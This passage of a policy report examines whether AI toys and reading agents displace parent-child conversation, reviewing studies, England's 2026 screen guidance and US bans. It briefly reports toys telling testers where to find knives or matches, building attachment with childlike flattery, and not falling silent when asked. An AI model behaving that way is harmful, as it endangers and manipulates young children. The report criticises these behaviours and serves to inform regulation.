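Lin and colleagues report an average of 36.3 turns for conversations that Floppy started and 7.7 for those that a parent or child started. These seem to be totals for each family, because their sum multiplied by 18, the number of families, equals the study's overall count of 792 turns. Dividing by the number of conversations gives about five turns per conversation when Floppy started it and two when a parent or child did. Some of that difference comes from the kind of question, since "Is that an octopus?" needs only a yes, while a question about sharing can prompt a longer answer, such as a story.

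Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the 125 conversations would have happened anyway. Parents who would normally ask about sharing may have let the rabbit ask instead. The app added about 27 turns to each reading if every turn that followed a prompt was extra, and none if the prompts only replaced parents' own questions. The higher figure is slightly more than the 20 turns lost in the invented hour with a talking toy. One parent said the habit carried over to reading without the app: "I pause it to be my own Floppy."

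Twelve of the 18 parents said their child had grown attached to Floppy, and several children asked to read with it again. In one family, an older sibling would take the phone and read the book to Floppy, so the design does not ensure that a parent takes part once someone else in the house can read.

Leech, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability of a Conversational Agent to Enhance Parent-Child Shared Reading*, compared shared reading with and without a conversational agent that asks questions. Twenty parents and their three- to five-year-olds talked nearly twice as much when reading with the agent as without it, and they still talked a lot when using it about a month later. Parents mostly built on the agent's questions instead of repeating them, which drew more answers from the children.

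The pilot and the later paper may well cover the same families, since the pilot also began with 20 pairs and lasted about a month. In the pilot, every family first read a book without the app, then watched videos about asking questions during a story, and then read with Floppy. If the later paper compares those two readings, the videos could explain as much of the increase as Floppy does.

### Whether prompts increase talk

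The best evidence comes from an e-book by Georgene Troseth's team, in which a character called Ramone asks questions about the story. Yang, Xia and colleagues recount in *The Role of Bilingual Discussion Prompts in Shared E-Book Reading* (2022) that parents from poorer families spoke more than three times as much with this version as other parents did with a version without questions, and used a wider vocabulary. The comparison families had the same story, so neither practice nor the novelty of an e-book can easily explain the result.

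A reading robot also seems to have helped. In *Social robots as conversational catalysts* (2025), 71 parent-child pairs completed six reading sessions with a robot. Parents and children had better conversations when the robot took an active part than when it only listened. This comparison controls for the excitement of having a robot in the room, but it doesn't show that families talked more than they would have without one.

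Some prompts address only the parent. *ContextQ* (Dietz Smith, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write questions about a story and shows one at the bottom of each e-book page. Twelve parents read two short fables with children aged four to six. Parents took an average of 30.8 turns talking about the book with questions on the screen and 13.4 without them, while children took 25.1 and 10.6. Families always read the book without questions first, so some of the increase may have come from their relaxing as the session went on.

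Parents liked not having to invent questions at the end of a working day, but disliked questions that only tested the child's knowledge of the plot. They preferred to ask how the mouse in the story felt or whether the child had ever needed help. Questions like these depend on what the parent knows about the child's life, so they give the parent a role that the software can't fill.

General advice seems to work less well than giving parents a question to ask their child at that moment. Stuckelman, Yaremych and Troseth (2023), in *A New Way to Co-Play With Digital Media*, randomly assigned 77 four-year-olds and their parents to two versions of a play app for two weeks. In one version, parents had to scroll through four slides of tips before each activity. The tips had no significant effect on the quality of interaction, a measure that included conversation. Among families who received the tips,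 those who kept them on screen longer interacted better, but this may be because attentive parents read more carefully. More than half of the parents had graduate or professional degrees, and tips might help more when parents know less about child development.

In *Can Interactive Apps Promote Parent-Child Conversations in Low-Income Families?*, Rowe, Turco and Blatt (2021) gave 76 families three phone apps. One suggests questions about the family's own photos, another lets the child put silly objects into nursery rhymes, and the third has parent and child record a dialogue between two animals. The researchers filmed each family using the apps at the start and again three weeks later. Children spoke in longer utterances at the second visit, and the increase was larger for those whose families had used the apps more often.

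Either practice with the apps or the enthusiasm of families who enjoy talking together could explain that result. All the families had the apps. The study randomly assigned some parents to receive extra information about talking with children, but Harvard's own summary, *Can Interactive Apps Promote Parent-Child Conversations?*, reports no overall difference between the groups. The researchers also filmed the families with a toy and an e-book, which could have provided a useful comparison, but the paper covers only the apps.

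Comparing a prompted e-book with an unprompted one may overstate the prompt's benefit. Munzer, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Verbalizations and Toddler Responses With Touchscreen Tablet Nursery Rhyme Apps*, found fewer back-and-forth exchanges between parents and toddlers with tablets than with printed books. A prompt in an e-book might only restore talk lost to the tablet. Floppy avoids this problem by working with a printed book.

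### Whether the extra talk teaches anything

The children who read with Ramone learned no more than those who read without him, even though their parents talked much more. A couple of readings may be too few for extra conversation to affect test scores, especially when both groups hear the same story.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their own trial, which randomly assigned 107 pairs of parents and children aged three to seven in China to an English e-book with or without questions in both English and Chinese. After two readings, children who had the questions understood and retold the story better, but both groups learned about the same number of words. The researchers studied conversation only in 20 videos from the group with questions, so they can't tell whether the questions increased it. Half of the questions came with multiple-choice answers, and the e-book gave feedback,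 so the children may have benefited from the software's questions, as children did in the smart speaker trials, without any extra talk from their parents.

The most encouraging result for vocabulary comes from text messages to parents, which don't involve the child's device. In *Talking about Words Boosts Preschool-Age Children's Vocabulary*, Rury, Kalil and colleagues (2025) texted parents of nearly 600 preschoolers three times a week for six months, suggesting ways to talk about words, and the children's vocabulary improved. A few texts a week require much less effort from a parent than the British programme of 20 minutes a day, which many families didn't complete. The maker of an AI toy could send parents similar messages, though nobody knows whether they would make up for talk that the toy had displaced.

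### What studies of language-model systems measure

StoryMate, the reading app whose questions sometimes sounded too adult, has a chatbot that talks directly to the child. It calls the child by name, acts like a friend of the same age and brings in favourite characters. Parents can see a record of what the child has read. *Characterizing LLM-Empowered Personalized Story-Reading and Interaction for Children* reports the opinions of 12 children, 14 parents and 13 education experts who tried the app for about 15 to 20 minutes. The researchers didn't measure talk between parents and children.

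The AI storytime app can narrate the book, ask the questions and respond to the answers, so a parent has little left to do, although Dakuo Wang, one of its developers, says in Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers develop AI-powered storytime tool to support children's literacy* that they are building it "not to replace human parents". The app's larger test is in second- and third-grade classrooms in California, so it won't show what happens to reading at home.

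In a small pilot, the British innovation charity Nesta looked more closely at what an app replaces. Families spent a month using TANDEM, a generative AI app for making up and reading stories together. Nesta found that shared reading on the app replaced watching YouTube in some homes, and some parents without a regular reading routine said they read with their child more often. These findings rely on reports from parents who knew what the app was for.

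| System | Did researchers measure parent-child talk? | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Floppy, Lin and colleagues | Yes | No reading without the app |
| Floppy-style agent, Leech and colleagues | Yes | Reading without the agent |
| Ramone e-book | Yes | Other families, same story without questions |
| Robot in *Social robots as conversational catalysts* | Yes | A robot that only listened |
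| *ContextQ* | Yes | The same families, earlier book without questions |
| Play app with tips, Stuckelman and colleagues | Yes, within a wider rating | Other families, same app without tips |
| Three Harvard apps, Rowe and colleagues | Yes | The same families and apps, three weeks earlier |
| Bilingual e-book, Yang and colleagues | Only described, in 20 videos | Nothing |
| StoryMate | No | Nothing |
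| TANDEM | No, parents reported how often they read | Parents' accounts of earlier habits |

Such measurement is less common than the table suggests. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 53 studies of families learning with large language models, 44 of them centred on a parent and child. The review lists only nine under shared family learning and interaction, and some of those collected opinions about a design instead of observing a family using it. It cites just two for dialogue and turn-taking, *ContextQ* and a system for autistic children who speak very little.

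Luo and colleagues' review also describes CharacterCritique, which gives children contrasting views of a story through several AI characters. Parents and children who read with it had fewer rounds of dialogue than those who read traditionally, though they covered more topics. That may be a good trade for a child learning to think critically, but a study that measured only critical thinking would have missed the drop in dialogue. The review covers only human-computer interaction outlets, so it may have missed studies by psychologists or speech therapists.

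### Ranking the limits

Companies could build in several other limits, by choice or because the law requires them. This ranking reflects how well the evidence supports each one for protecting children's talk and language. Some lower-ranked limits may be worth having for other reasons.

| Rank | Design limit | Best evidence | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Co-use prompts during a shared activity | Experiments in which parents talked more | A busy parent ignores them |
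| 2 | Parent-present modes | A four-week randomised trial, on maths | The family uses the product without a parent |
| 3 | Age gates | Experiments on how babies and toddlers learn from screens | A younger sibling picks up the toy |
| 4 | Session caps | Estimates of talk lost per hour | Television fills the time |
| 5 | Sending the child to an adult | Indirect, from prompts to parents | No adult is free |
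| 6 | No claims of friendship or love | None on talk | The child grows attached anyway |
| 7 | No pleas to keep playing | None on talk | The toy holds attention in other ways |

**Parent-present modes** require or encourage an adult to take part. Results from the maths storybook trial by Zeng and colleagues favoured reading with a parent and a robot together, but the trial couldn't isolate the parent's effect and didn't test whether parents and children talked more.

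These modes are limited because families can usually choose another. *StoryBuddy* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) has a mode in which the parent reads with the chatbot and helps when the conversation breaks down, and another that requires less of the parent. On a busy evening, parents are likely to choose the second. A toy could be designed to work only when it detects an adult's voice, but Gabbo and ELLA struggled to tell speakers apart, and the voice may come from someone on the phone. The English survey of two-year-olds also suggested that having an adult in the room may not be enough. Floppy's design is better because it gives the adult a task, but it would be hard to sell to a parent who wants a toy to occupy his child while he cooks.

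**Age gates** keep a product from talking to children below a certain age. The youngest children probably face the most risk and benefit least. Babies and toddlers learned less reliably from screens than from people, and none of the reading-agent trials included them. This supports keeping conversational toys away from children under three, mainly because the toys have no proven benefit at that age, although harm hasn't been proven either. The case for a gate at six is much weaker because it would exclude many of the children who learned from reading agents. However, those agents asked carefully prepared questions, which most toys don't do.

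An age gate is also easy to get around. The parent usually enters the child's age, and a two-year-old can pick up her brother's talking bear whatever its settings. A toy that guessed age from a child's voice would have to process the speech of the children it was supposed to exclude. An age limit may therefore do more good on the box, where parents see it before buying, than in the software.

**Session caps** switch the product off after a set time. On the earlier estimates, cutting use from two hours a day to half an hour would preserve about 30 exchanges a day between a child and adults. If kept up from infancy to age four, this would raise the child's score on a language test by roughly a third of a point. The benefit could disappear if the child watches television instead, because television may displace about as much talk. The child would also lose any benefit from the toy's replies.

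When a child uses an AI toy may matter more than the total time spent with it. A toy that shut off before bedtime couldn't replace a parent's bedtime story, so it might protect more conversation than a toy with a daily time limit, but no study has compared the two. A company that sells extra hours by subscription also has a reason to make its daily limit easy to lift.

When Gremmy needed its charger, it did not **send the child to an adult**. Shah and Murphy-Reuter propose that toys should direct children to a trusted adult at such moments. This is sensible because the child has a real reason to ask, and an adult should be handling the charger anyway. Smart speakers had a similar effect by accident when they misunderstood children and parents stepped in to help, but nobody has tested a toy that does it on purpose.

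Handoffs to a parent probably can't make up for much lost talk by themselves. Suppose each successful handoff starts a conversation of five turns, as Floppy's questions did. A toy that displaces 20 exchanges in an hour would need four successful handoffs to make up for them. If parents respond only half the time, the toy would have to send the child to them eight times an hour. A parent trying to answer email would soon turn the feature off or send the child back to the toy.

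Handoffs are easier to defend when they are rare and the child needs a person, such as when she is upset or asks about her family. They also have to sound kind, because "Ask a grown-up" can be as dismissive as Gabbo's reminder about its guidelines. For ordinary questions, the toy could wait and suggest something to talk about at dinner. Alternatively, the company could text the parent, and texting is closer to what Rury and colleagues tested.

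A rule of **no claims of friendship or love** would stop a toy from telling a child that it loves her or is her best friend. The aim is to make her less attached to the toy, so that she spends less time with it and takes her feelings to people. But the rule may not reduce attachment. Children have always loved toys that don't speak, and two-thirds of the parents saw an attachment to Floppy, which could do little more than ask set questions and say goodbye.

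A ban on certain phrases would also leave a character with other ways to build a bond. StoryMate's developers used the child's name, praise and a friendly, childlike manner to build an emotional bond and hold attention. These techniques don't require the word "friend", and 11 of the 12 children wanted StoryMate as a reading companion. There is still a good case for the ban, because a toy that says "I love you" is telling a small child something false. But the evidence doesn't show that it would increase conversation at home.

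A rule against **pleas to keep playing** would stop a toy from saying that it will be sad if the child leaves. This should make it easier for a child to go when her father calls her to dinner, and so protect their conversation at the table. None of the studies of toys or reading agents compared products with and without such pleas, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A toy can also keep a child talking without pleading, by ending every reply with a question, stopping a story at an exciting point or promising a surprise tomorrow. Banning questions would be a mistake, because questions made the reading agents useful. A better rule would require a toy to fall silent when a child or parent asks it to in any ordinary way, which Elias's toy did not do. A tester could check this in an afternoon.

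## Official advice and law on AI for young children

Few governments regulate the design details of AI toys. England advises parents to keep such toys away from children under five, and California and New York have banned their sale for several years. Legislators have mostly responded to toys that talked about sex or told testers where to find knives. Lost conversation between parents and children is seldom the main reason for such advice or laws, though a toy that avoids those topics could still displace it.

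### England's guidance

The UK government published its first guidance for parents on screen use by under-fives in March 2026. It applies to England and draws on these recommendations from the Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group:

| Age | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Under two | No screens, except for shared activities such as video calls with relatives, family photos and e-books |
| Two to five | At most an hour a day, ideally in stretches of 30 minutes or less, away from meals and bedtime, and seldom alone |
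| All under-fives | No AI tools, toys or chatbots "until the present state of knowledge improves" |

The group acknowledges that it didn't base the time limits directly on evidence. It found no convincing evidence for any particular threshold, and studies that tested other official limits found little difference between children above and below them. It chose an hour partly because studies show little harm below that level, and partly because young children also need time for sleep, play and conversation. English two-year-olds average about an hour more than the limit. By the earlier estimates, keeping to the limit might raise the average child's language score by 0.2 to 1.3 points if the lost talk came back.

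The group was stricter about under-twos because it found little research on them. Its exception for video calls has some experimental support. Toddlers in Roseberry's experiment learned new verbs over video chat but not from a recording, though they had already turned two.

The advisory group's advice on AI doesn't mention smart speakers, but Gingerbread's *New guidance on screentime for under-5s* (2026), a summary of the government's guidance by a charity for single parents, lists "smart assistants" among the things to avoid. ADPH, the association of public health directors, refers only to "AI toys or tools". Education Hub's *New advice for parents on screen time for young children* (2026), a government blog post about the guidance, leaves out AI altogether.

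In a BBC News report, *Screen time for under-fives should be limited to one hour a day*, Vicki Shotbolt of the online safety organisation Parent Zone calls the idea of keeping small children away from AI speakers "probably flawed". She says that if a family has one, the child will talk to it. She is probably right, and stopping them would achieve little, because the average child in the Dutch survey used a speaker alone for entertainment less than once a week.

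The Department for Education's *Screen use* similarly asks nurseries to avoid letting children use AI, including toys with built-in AI, until better evidence is available. The case for caution is stronger in a nursery than at home, because there is always an adult nearby whose talk the toy could displace. A nursery also loses little by doing without the toy.

### Does the AI advice meet the group's own conditions?

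The advisory group relied on the precautionary principle, a policy approach for cases where nobody knows how large a risk is. By the group's definition, there should be good reason to expect that acting will reduce the risk, and some evidence that it will. The group writes that where it saw good reason for concern, it advised measures that were proportionate, likely to reduce harm and unlikely to cause it. It doesn't apply each of these conditions to AI toys, and its advice meets some better than others.

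AI toys give good reason for concern, but more for what they say than for their effects on language. Toys have told testers how to light a match, and Gabbo responded badly to a sad three-year-old. The group listed its AI advice under safety, next to parental controls and social media accounts, rather than with its advice on talking to children. The concern about language is reasonable but rests mainly on evidence from other devices, such as the electronic toys in Sosa's experiment.

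The advice is more likely to reduce some harms than others. Keeping a toy out of the house prevents it from telling a child where the matches are, but may not restore any conversation if television takes its place. The group's other advice allows for this, since it considers half an hour of passive viewing unlikely to harm a child over two.

A parent who follows the guidance can therefore leave a four-year-old with a cartoon, but not with a smart speaker that reads a story and asks questions about it. Yet in the American reading trial, children understood a story better with such a speaker than with an adult who read straight through. The difference in treatment is partly justified because parents can check a cartoon in advance, while an open-ended toy may say something they could not have checked. That argument is much weaker for a reading agent with a fixed script.

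Whether the advice is proportionate depends on the child's age. A family that hasn't bought an AI toy can follow it with very little effort, and a one-year-old misses nothing of proven value. But children from about age three have learned from reading agents, so a blanket rule up to the fifth birthday excludes something that can help them learn. An exception for well-tested reading software, used with a parent, would fit the evidence better.

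Going without an AI toy is unlikely to harm most children, but disabled children may be an exception. The group exempts assistive technology with screens from its time limits because some children need it to communicate, but its advice on AI has no such exemption. For example, a four-year-old who can't speak might use a tablet that turns pictures into sentences. If the maker added AI to predict the next word, the advice, read literally, would rule the tablet out, even though the group clearly wants families to keep technology that helps a disabled child.

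The group also doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to change its advice. It asks the government to give parents guidance on using AI toys, which suggests it expects some families to use them anyway.

### Who carries the burden

The Education Policy Institute argues in *Does the government’s new guidance on screen time for under-5s* (2026) that the guidance makes families responsible for a problem they didn't create. Schools use screens and school inspectors encourage them to, while parents need to be online for much of daily life. If the limits are unrealistic, the institute argues, trying to keep to them may make parenting harder by adding to families' stress.

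The institute offers no evidence that this has happened, but the survey figures suggest that the poorest families would have to cut screen time most to meet the limits. To keep to an hour a day, two-year-olds in the poorest fifth of English families would have to cut an average of 119 minutes, compared with 37 minutes in the richest fifth. The group recognises that watching together, one of the best protections it recommends, may be hardest for working parents who are short of time. One mother told its researchers that her two-year-old watches television "when I'm trying to cook dinner – I'm a single mum". Gingerbread, in its summary, softens the hour limit by telling parents not to worry if some days look different.

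Parents seem to like the guidance. The Department for Education's *New guidance on screen use for children aged 5–16* (2026) reports polling in which 86% supported the advice for under-fives and 82% said it was already helping families. The polling doesn't show how many parents follow the advice, or whether it leads them to talk more with their children.

The institute's objection applies less to AI toys than to television, because most families don't own an AI toy, and not buying one is easier than giving up something that lets a parent cook every evening. But the institute also notes that parents asked how to manage younger children who have older siblings, which the guidance doesn't cover. A family with a six-year-old and a two-year-old can own a talking robot for the older child without ignoring any advice for under-fives, but the younger child will want to play with it too.

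### What other advisers recommend

Common Sense Media advises parents not to give AI toys to children aged 5 and under, and to be extremely cautious with them for children aged 6 to 12. England's rule stops at the fifth birthday, so it doesn't cover five-year-olds. Common Sense Media's main reasons are that the toys are designed to encourage attachment, say inappropriate things, record children in private spaces and often work badly. Michael Robb, its head of research, also warned about technologies that "may replace human interaction" without clear benefits for development.

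The evidence fits the age limit poorly because the testers set their accounts to ages 6 to 13, so they didn't directly test what the toys say to a four-year-old. The toys might be more careful at a younger setting, or might understand less of what a younger child says. The case against giving the toys to under-fives depends more on what researchers know about young children than on these tests.

The Canadian Paediatric Society comes closest to giving displacement as its reason. It advises against AI toys and AI-generated videos for children under five because they "need face-to-face interaction with humans who care about them". Young children do need this, but that doesn't show how much of it they lose by spending half an hour with an AI toy. They can still get plenty of human conversation on a day when they use one.

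Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that a good toy is 90% child and 10% toy, and says AI toys often break it. The rule fits Sosa's results, but it concerns what a toy gets a child to do, not whether the toy uses AI. Many electronic toys without AI would fail. A reading agent that stops to ask questions about the story would do better than an audiobook because it gets the child to do more.

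### American laws and bills

American states have gone further than giving advice. These are the main laws and bills, with their most recent known status:

| Measure | Status | Main provisions | Does it address displaced talk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion-chatbot law | Signed October 2025 | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI, break reminders, rules on self-harm | No |
| California's toy moratorium | Signed September 2026, ends January 2031 | No making or selling toys with companion chatbots | Only by removing the toys |
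| California's Adam's Law | Signed September 2026, main duties start July 2027 | Time limits, risk assessments, audits, limits on emotional reliance | Partly, through time limits |
| New York's toy ban | Signed November 2026, lasts five years | No AI chatbot toys | Only by removing the toys |
| Pennsylvania's House Bill 2637 | Committee hearing in September 2026 | Three-year pause on chatbot toys | Only by removing the toys |
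| AI Children's Toy Safety Act (federal) | Introduced in the House, April 2026 | National ban on chatbot toys | Only by removing the toys |
| Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act (federal) | Through a Senate committee, August 2026 | Research and a plan of action by federal agencies | Possibly, through the research |
| CHATBOT Act (federal) | Senate bill, April 2026 | Family accounts, privacy, limits on manipulative features | Only if parents use the controls to limit use |

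California's 2025 law offers preschoolers little protection. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a company that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Few three-year-olds would talk to a chatbot long enough to get the reminder, and those who did might not understand it.

California's toy moratorium has much more effect. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) bans making or selling any toy that includes a companion chatbot. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A toy is a physical product for children under 16 to play with. California laws without an urgency clause usually take effect the following January, so shops can probably still sell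 these toys this Christmas.

Under this definition, families can keep the toys they already own. Apps that talk to a child on a tablet stay on sale because they aren't physical toys. Ordinary smart speakers also stay on sale, as does the talking farm from Sosa's experiment, which doesn't hold a conversation. Toys like the farm have the best evidence of reducing parents' talk, but nobody has tested the kind of toy California banned for that effect.

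The reasons legislators gave help explain that. *SB 867* (2026), an April analysis of the bill by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, sets them out. Steve Padilla, the senator who wrote the bill, cited a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming a relationship with a chatbot, and toys that gave sexual advice or tips on finding knives. Children Now, the charity that sponsored the bill, argued that young children trust these machines too readily and may become attached to them.

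The consumer group CALPIRG came closest to addressing displacement when it warned that toys posing as friends might harm children's ability to form real relationships. The committee also quoted OpenAI's warning that people who bond with its model might need less human contact, but that warning was about users in general. None of these arguments concerns vocabulary or how much parents talk to their children.

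The bill's opponents included the Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns on civil liability and objected that the definition of a toy was too broad. Legislators later narrowed the definition from products for under-18s to physical products for under-16s. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* reports that the Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1, and presents the four-year moratorium as time to get safety standards right.

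New York followed on 24 November. King (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, reports that the state's ban covers talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots, and comes amid concern about the toys' conversations with children. Other states may also restrict these toys. Altoona Mirror's *Panel weighs 3-year pause on sales of AI-enabled toys* (2026) describes the hearing in Pennsylvania, and Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that campaigners are urging more states to act. The campaigners' main evidence is again of unsafe conversations and poor privacy.

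### Time limits in Adam's Law

California's other new law comes closer to addressing the loss of talk between parents and young children. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Even OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies, from July 2027, to limit children's chatbot use to an hour per session and two hours a day, stop the chatbot from remembering past conversations and turn off push notifications. These are default settings that only a parent can change. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The rules would presumably apply to talking toys that Californian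 families already own, as long as the company keeps the chatbot running.

The limits suit teenagers better than preschoolers. Based on the earlier estimates, two hours a day with a talking toy from infancy to age four would lower a child's language score by about half a point. The limit also applies to each company separately, so a child with products from two companies could have four hours a day. English parents, by contrast, are advised to allow no more than one hour a day across all screens, and no AI. Unlike advice, though, a default limit protects some children whose parents never open the settings.

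The law also requires companies to assess risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to pay for independent audits. Companies must consider only physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and discrimination, so a toy that halved the conversation in a home would probably pass. Adding language development and family interaction to the list would be a small change. It would require companies to assess these effects, which could produce the missing evidence on displacement.

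### What Congress might do

The strictest federal bill would ban chatbot toys nationwide. *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Office of Congressman Blake Moore, 2026) gives privacy, addictive use and explicit content as the reasons. It adds that many toymakers use chatbots from companies whose terms exclude young children. The bill would give manufacturers and shops 180 days to comply.

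A bipartisan bill from Senator Tammy Duckworth and others would begin with research. According to the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026), federal toy standards cover hazards such as choking, lead and fire, but not the AI inside a toy. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has told Congress that it lacks explicit authority to evaluate mental or emotional harm, so it may not be able to act against a toy that distresses children.

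The U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* lists topics for study, including educational outcomes from using AI toys outside school, parents' use of controls, and marketing to children. Agencies would have two years to produce a joint plan. Educational outcomes could include children's language, but only if someone decides to measure it.

The CHATBOT Act would give parents more control. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reports that the Act would make AI companies offer family accounts, protect children's privacy and ban advertising targeted at minors. The civil-liberties group EFF opposes it in Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The Act has a different weakness on displacement, because parental controls help parents who want less use, but a toy displaces the most talk when a busy parent is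 glad of the break.

### Bans, age limits, labels and tests

The effect on language is a weak reason to ban AI toys. If the 12% of American children under five whose parents own an AI toy all used it for an hour a day from infancy, a ban would raise the average language score of all children by about 0.03 points at age four. The heaviest users would gain more, and the average would rise more if the toys became common. Legislators who want a ban now need other reasons, and there are some good ones in how the toys talk with children and handle data.

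An age limit would fit the evidence on language better than California's ban, which also covers toys for teenagers. The case for a limit is strongest for children under three, as it is for age gates in software. But a company could print "6+" on the box and change nothing else, so a sales rule would have to depend on how the company advertises the toy as well as the age on the box.

Labels would leave the choice to parents. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports that Emily Goodacre of the Cambridge project suggests something like a nutrition label, describing a toy's language model, training data and safeguards. Many parents in her study didn't know where to find reliable information, so a label could help them avoid the worst products. But parents can't tell from the name of a language model whether the toy will displace conversation. It would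 be more useful to know whether the toy works when a parent joins in, and whether anyone has tested it with children of the age on the box.

Testing before sale is the most promising option because it could cover both safety and talk. Testers already know how to check whether a toy discusses sex or matches. To check its effect on talk, they could adapt Sosa's experiment, which needed only 26 families, and compare how much parents and children talk with the toy on and off. Such a test would still miss the talk lost when the parent leaves the room, and regulators would have to decide how large a drop is acceptable. But it would give companies a reason to design toys that let parents keep talking while their children use them.

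Governments need more research on AI toys. Spichak reports that companies sold an estimated 22 million of them in 2025. The Cambridge team's review found only seven studies, all from 2019 to 2022, and only one of the toys studied, a reading robot called Luka, is on sale.

A temporary ban makes sense if someone uses the time to learn more about the toys, but it can also hinder that research. California's ban covers manufacture as well as sale and has no exception for research, so a company there couldn't legally build a safer version for a trial. New York's bill would also have set up a committee after four years to study long-term effects on children, according to a summary that the Toy Association, the industry's trade group, wrote while the bill was pending. By then, few young children in the state would probably have had such a toy for long, so the committee would have had to rely on studies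 from elsewhere.

### Families with less help

A ban on companion toys would matter most for children who would otherwise have no one to talk to. A parent who works nights and has no relatives nearby may want something to talk to a four-year-old for half an hour while she sleeps or cooks. Nobody has shown that a companion toy improves such a child's language, but any loss from a ban would fall on the families with the fewest alternatives.

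Governments that ban AI toys could offer parents an alternative. Text messages like those Rury and colleagues tested cost very little, but they don't give parents a break. Only another person can both look after a child and talk to her as a parent would, but childcare costs far more than text messages or AI toys.

Disabled children need clearer rules. The advisory group cites reviews that link assistive devices to better outcomes for young children with disabilities, and notes that screens can give these children and their parents much-needed respite. Unlike an AI companion, a communication aid speaks to other people for the child, so it creates conversations that couldn't otherwise happen.

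California's toy law shouldn't affect most communication aids, because they aren't toys and aren't designed to act as friends. But its exemptions cover customer-service bots, some video games and simple smart speakers, not assistive products. The ban could therefore apply to a conversational robot that is sold as a toy but used by a speech therapist. An exemption in both the law and England's advice for products that help disabled children communicate would remove the doubt, with little downside for anyone else.
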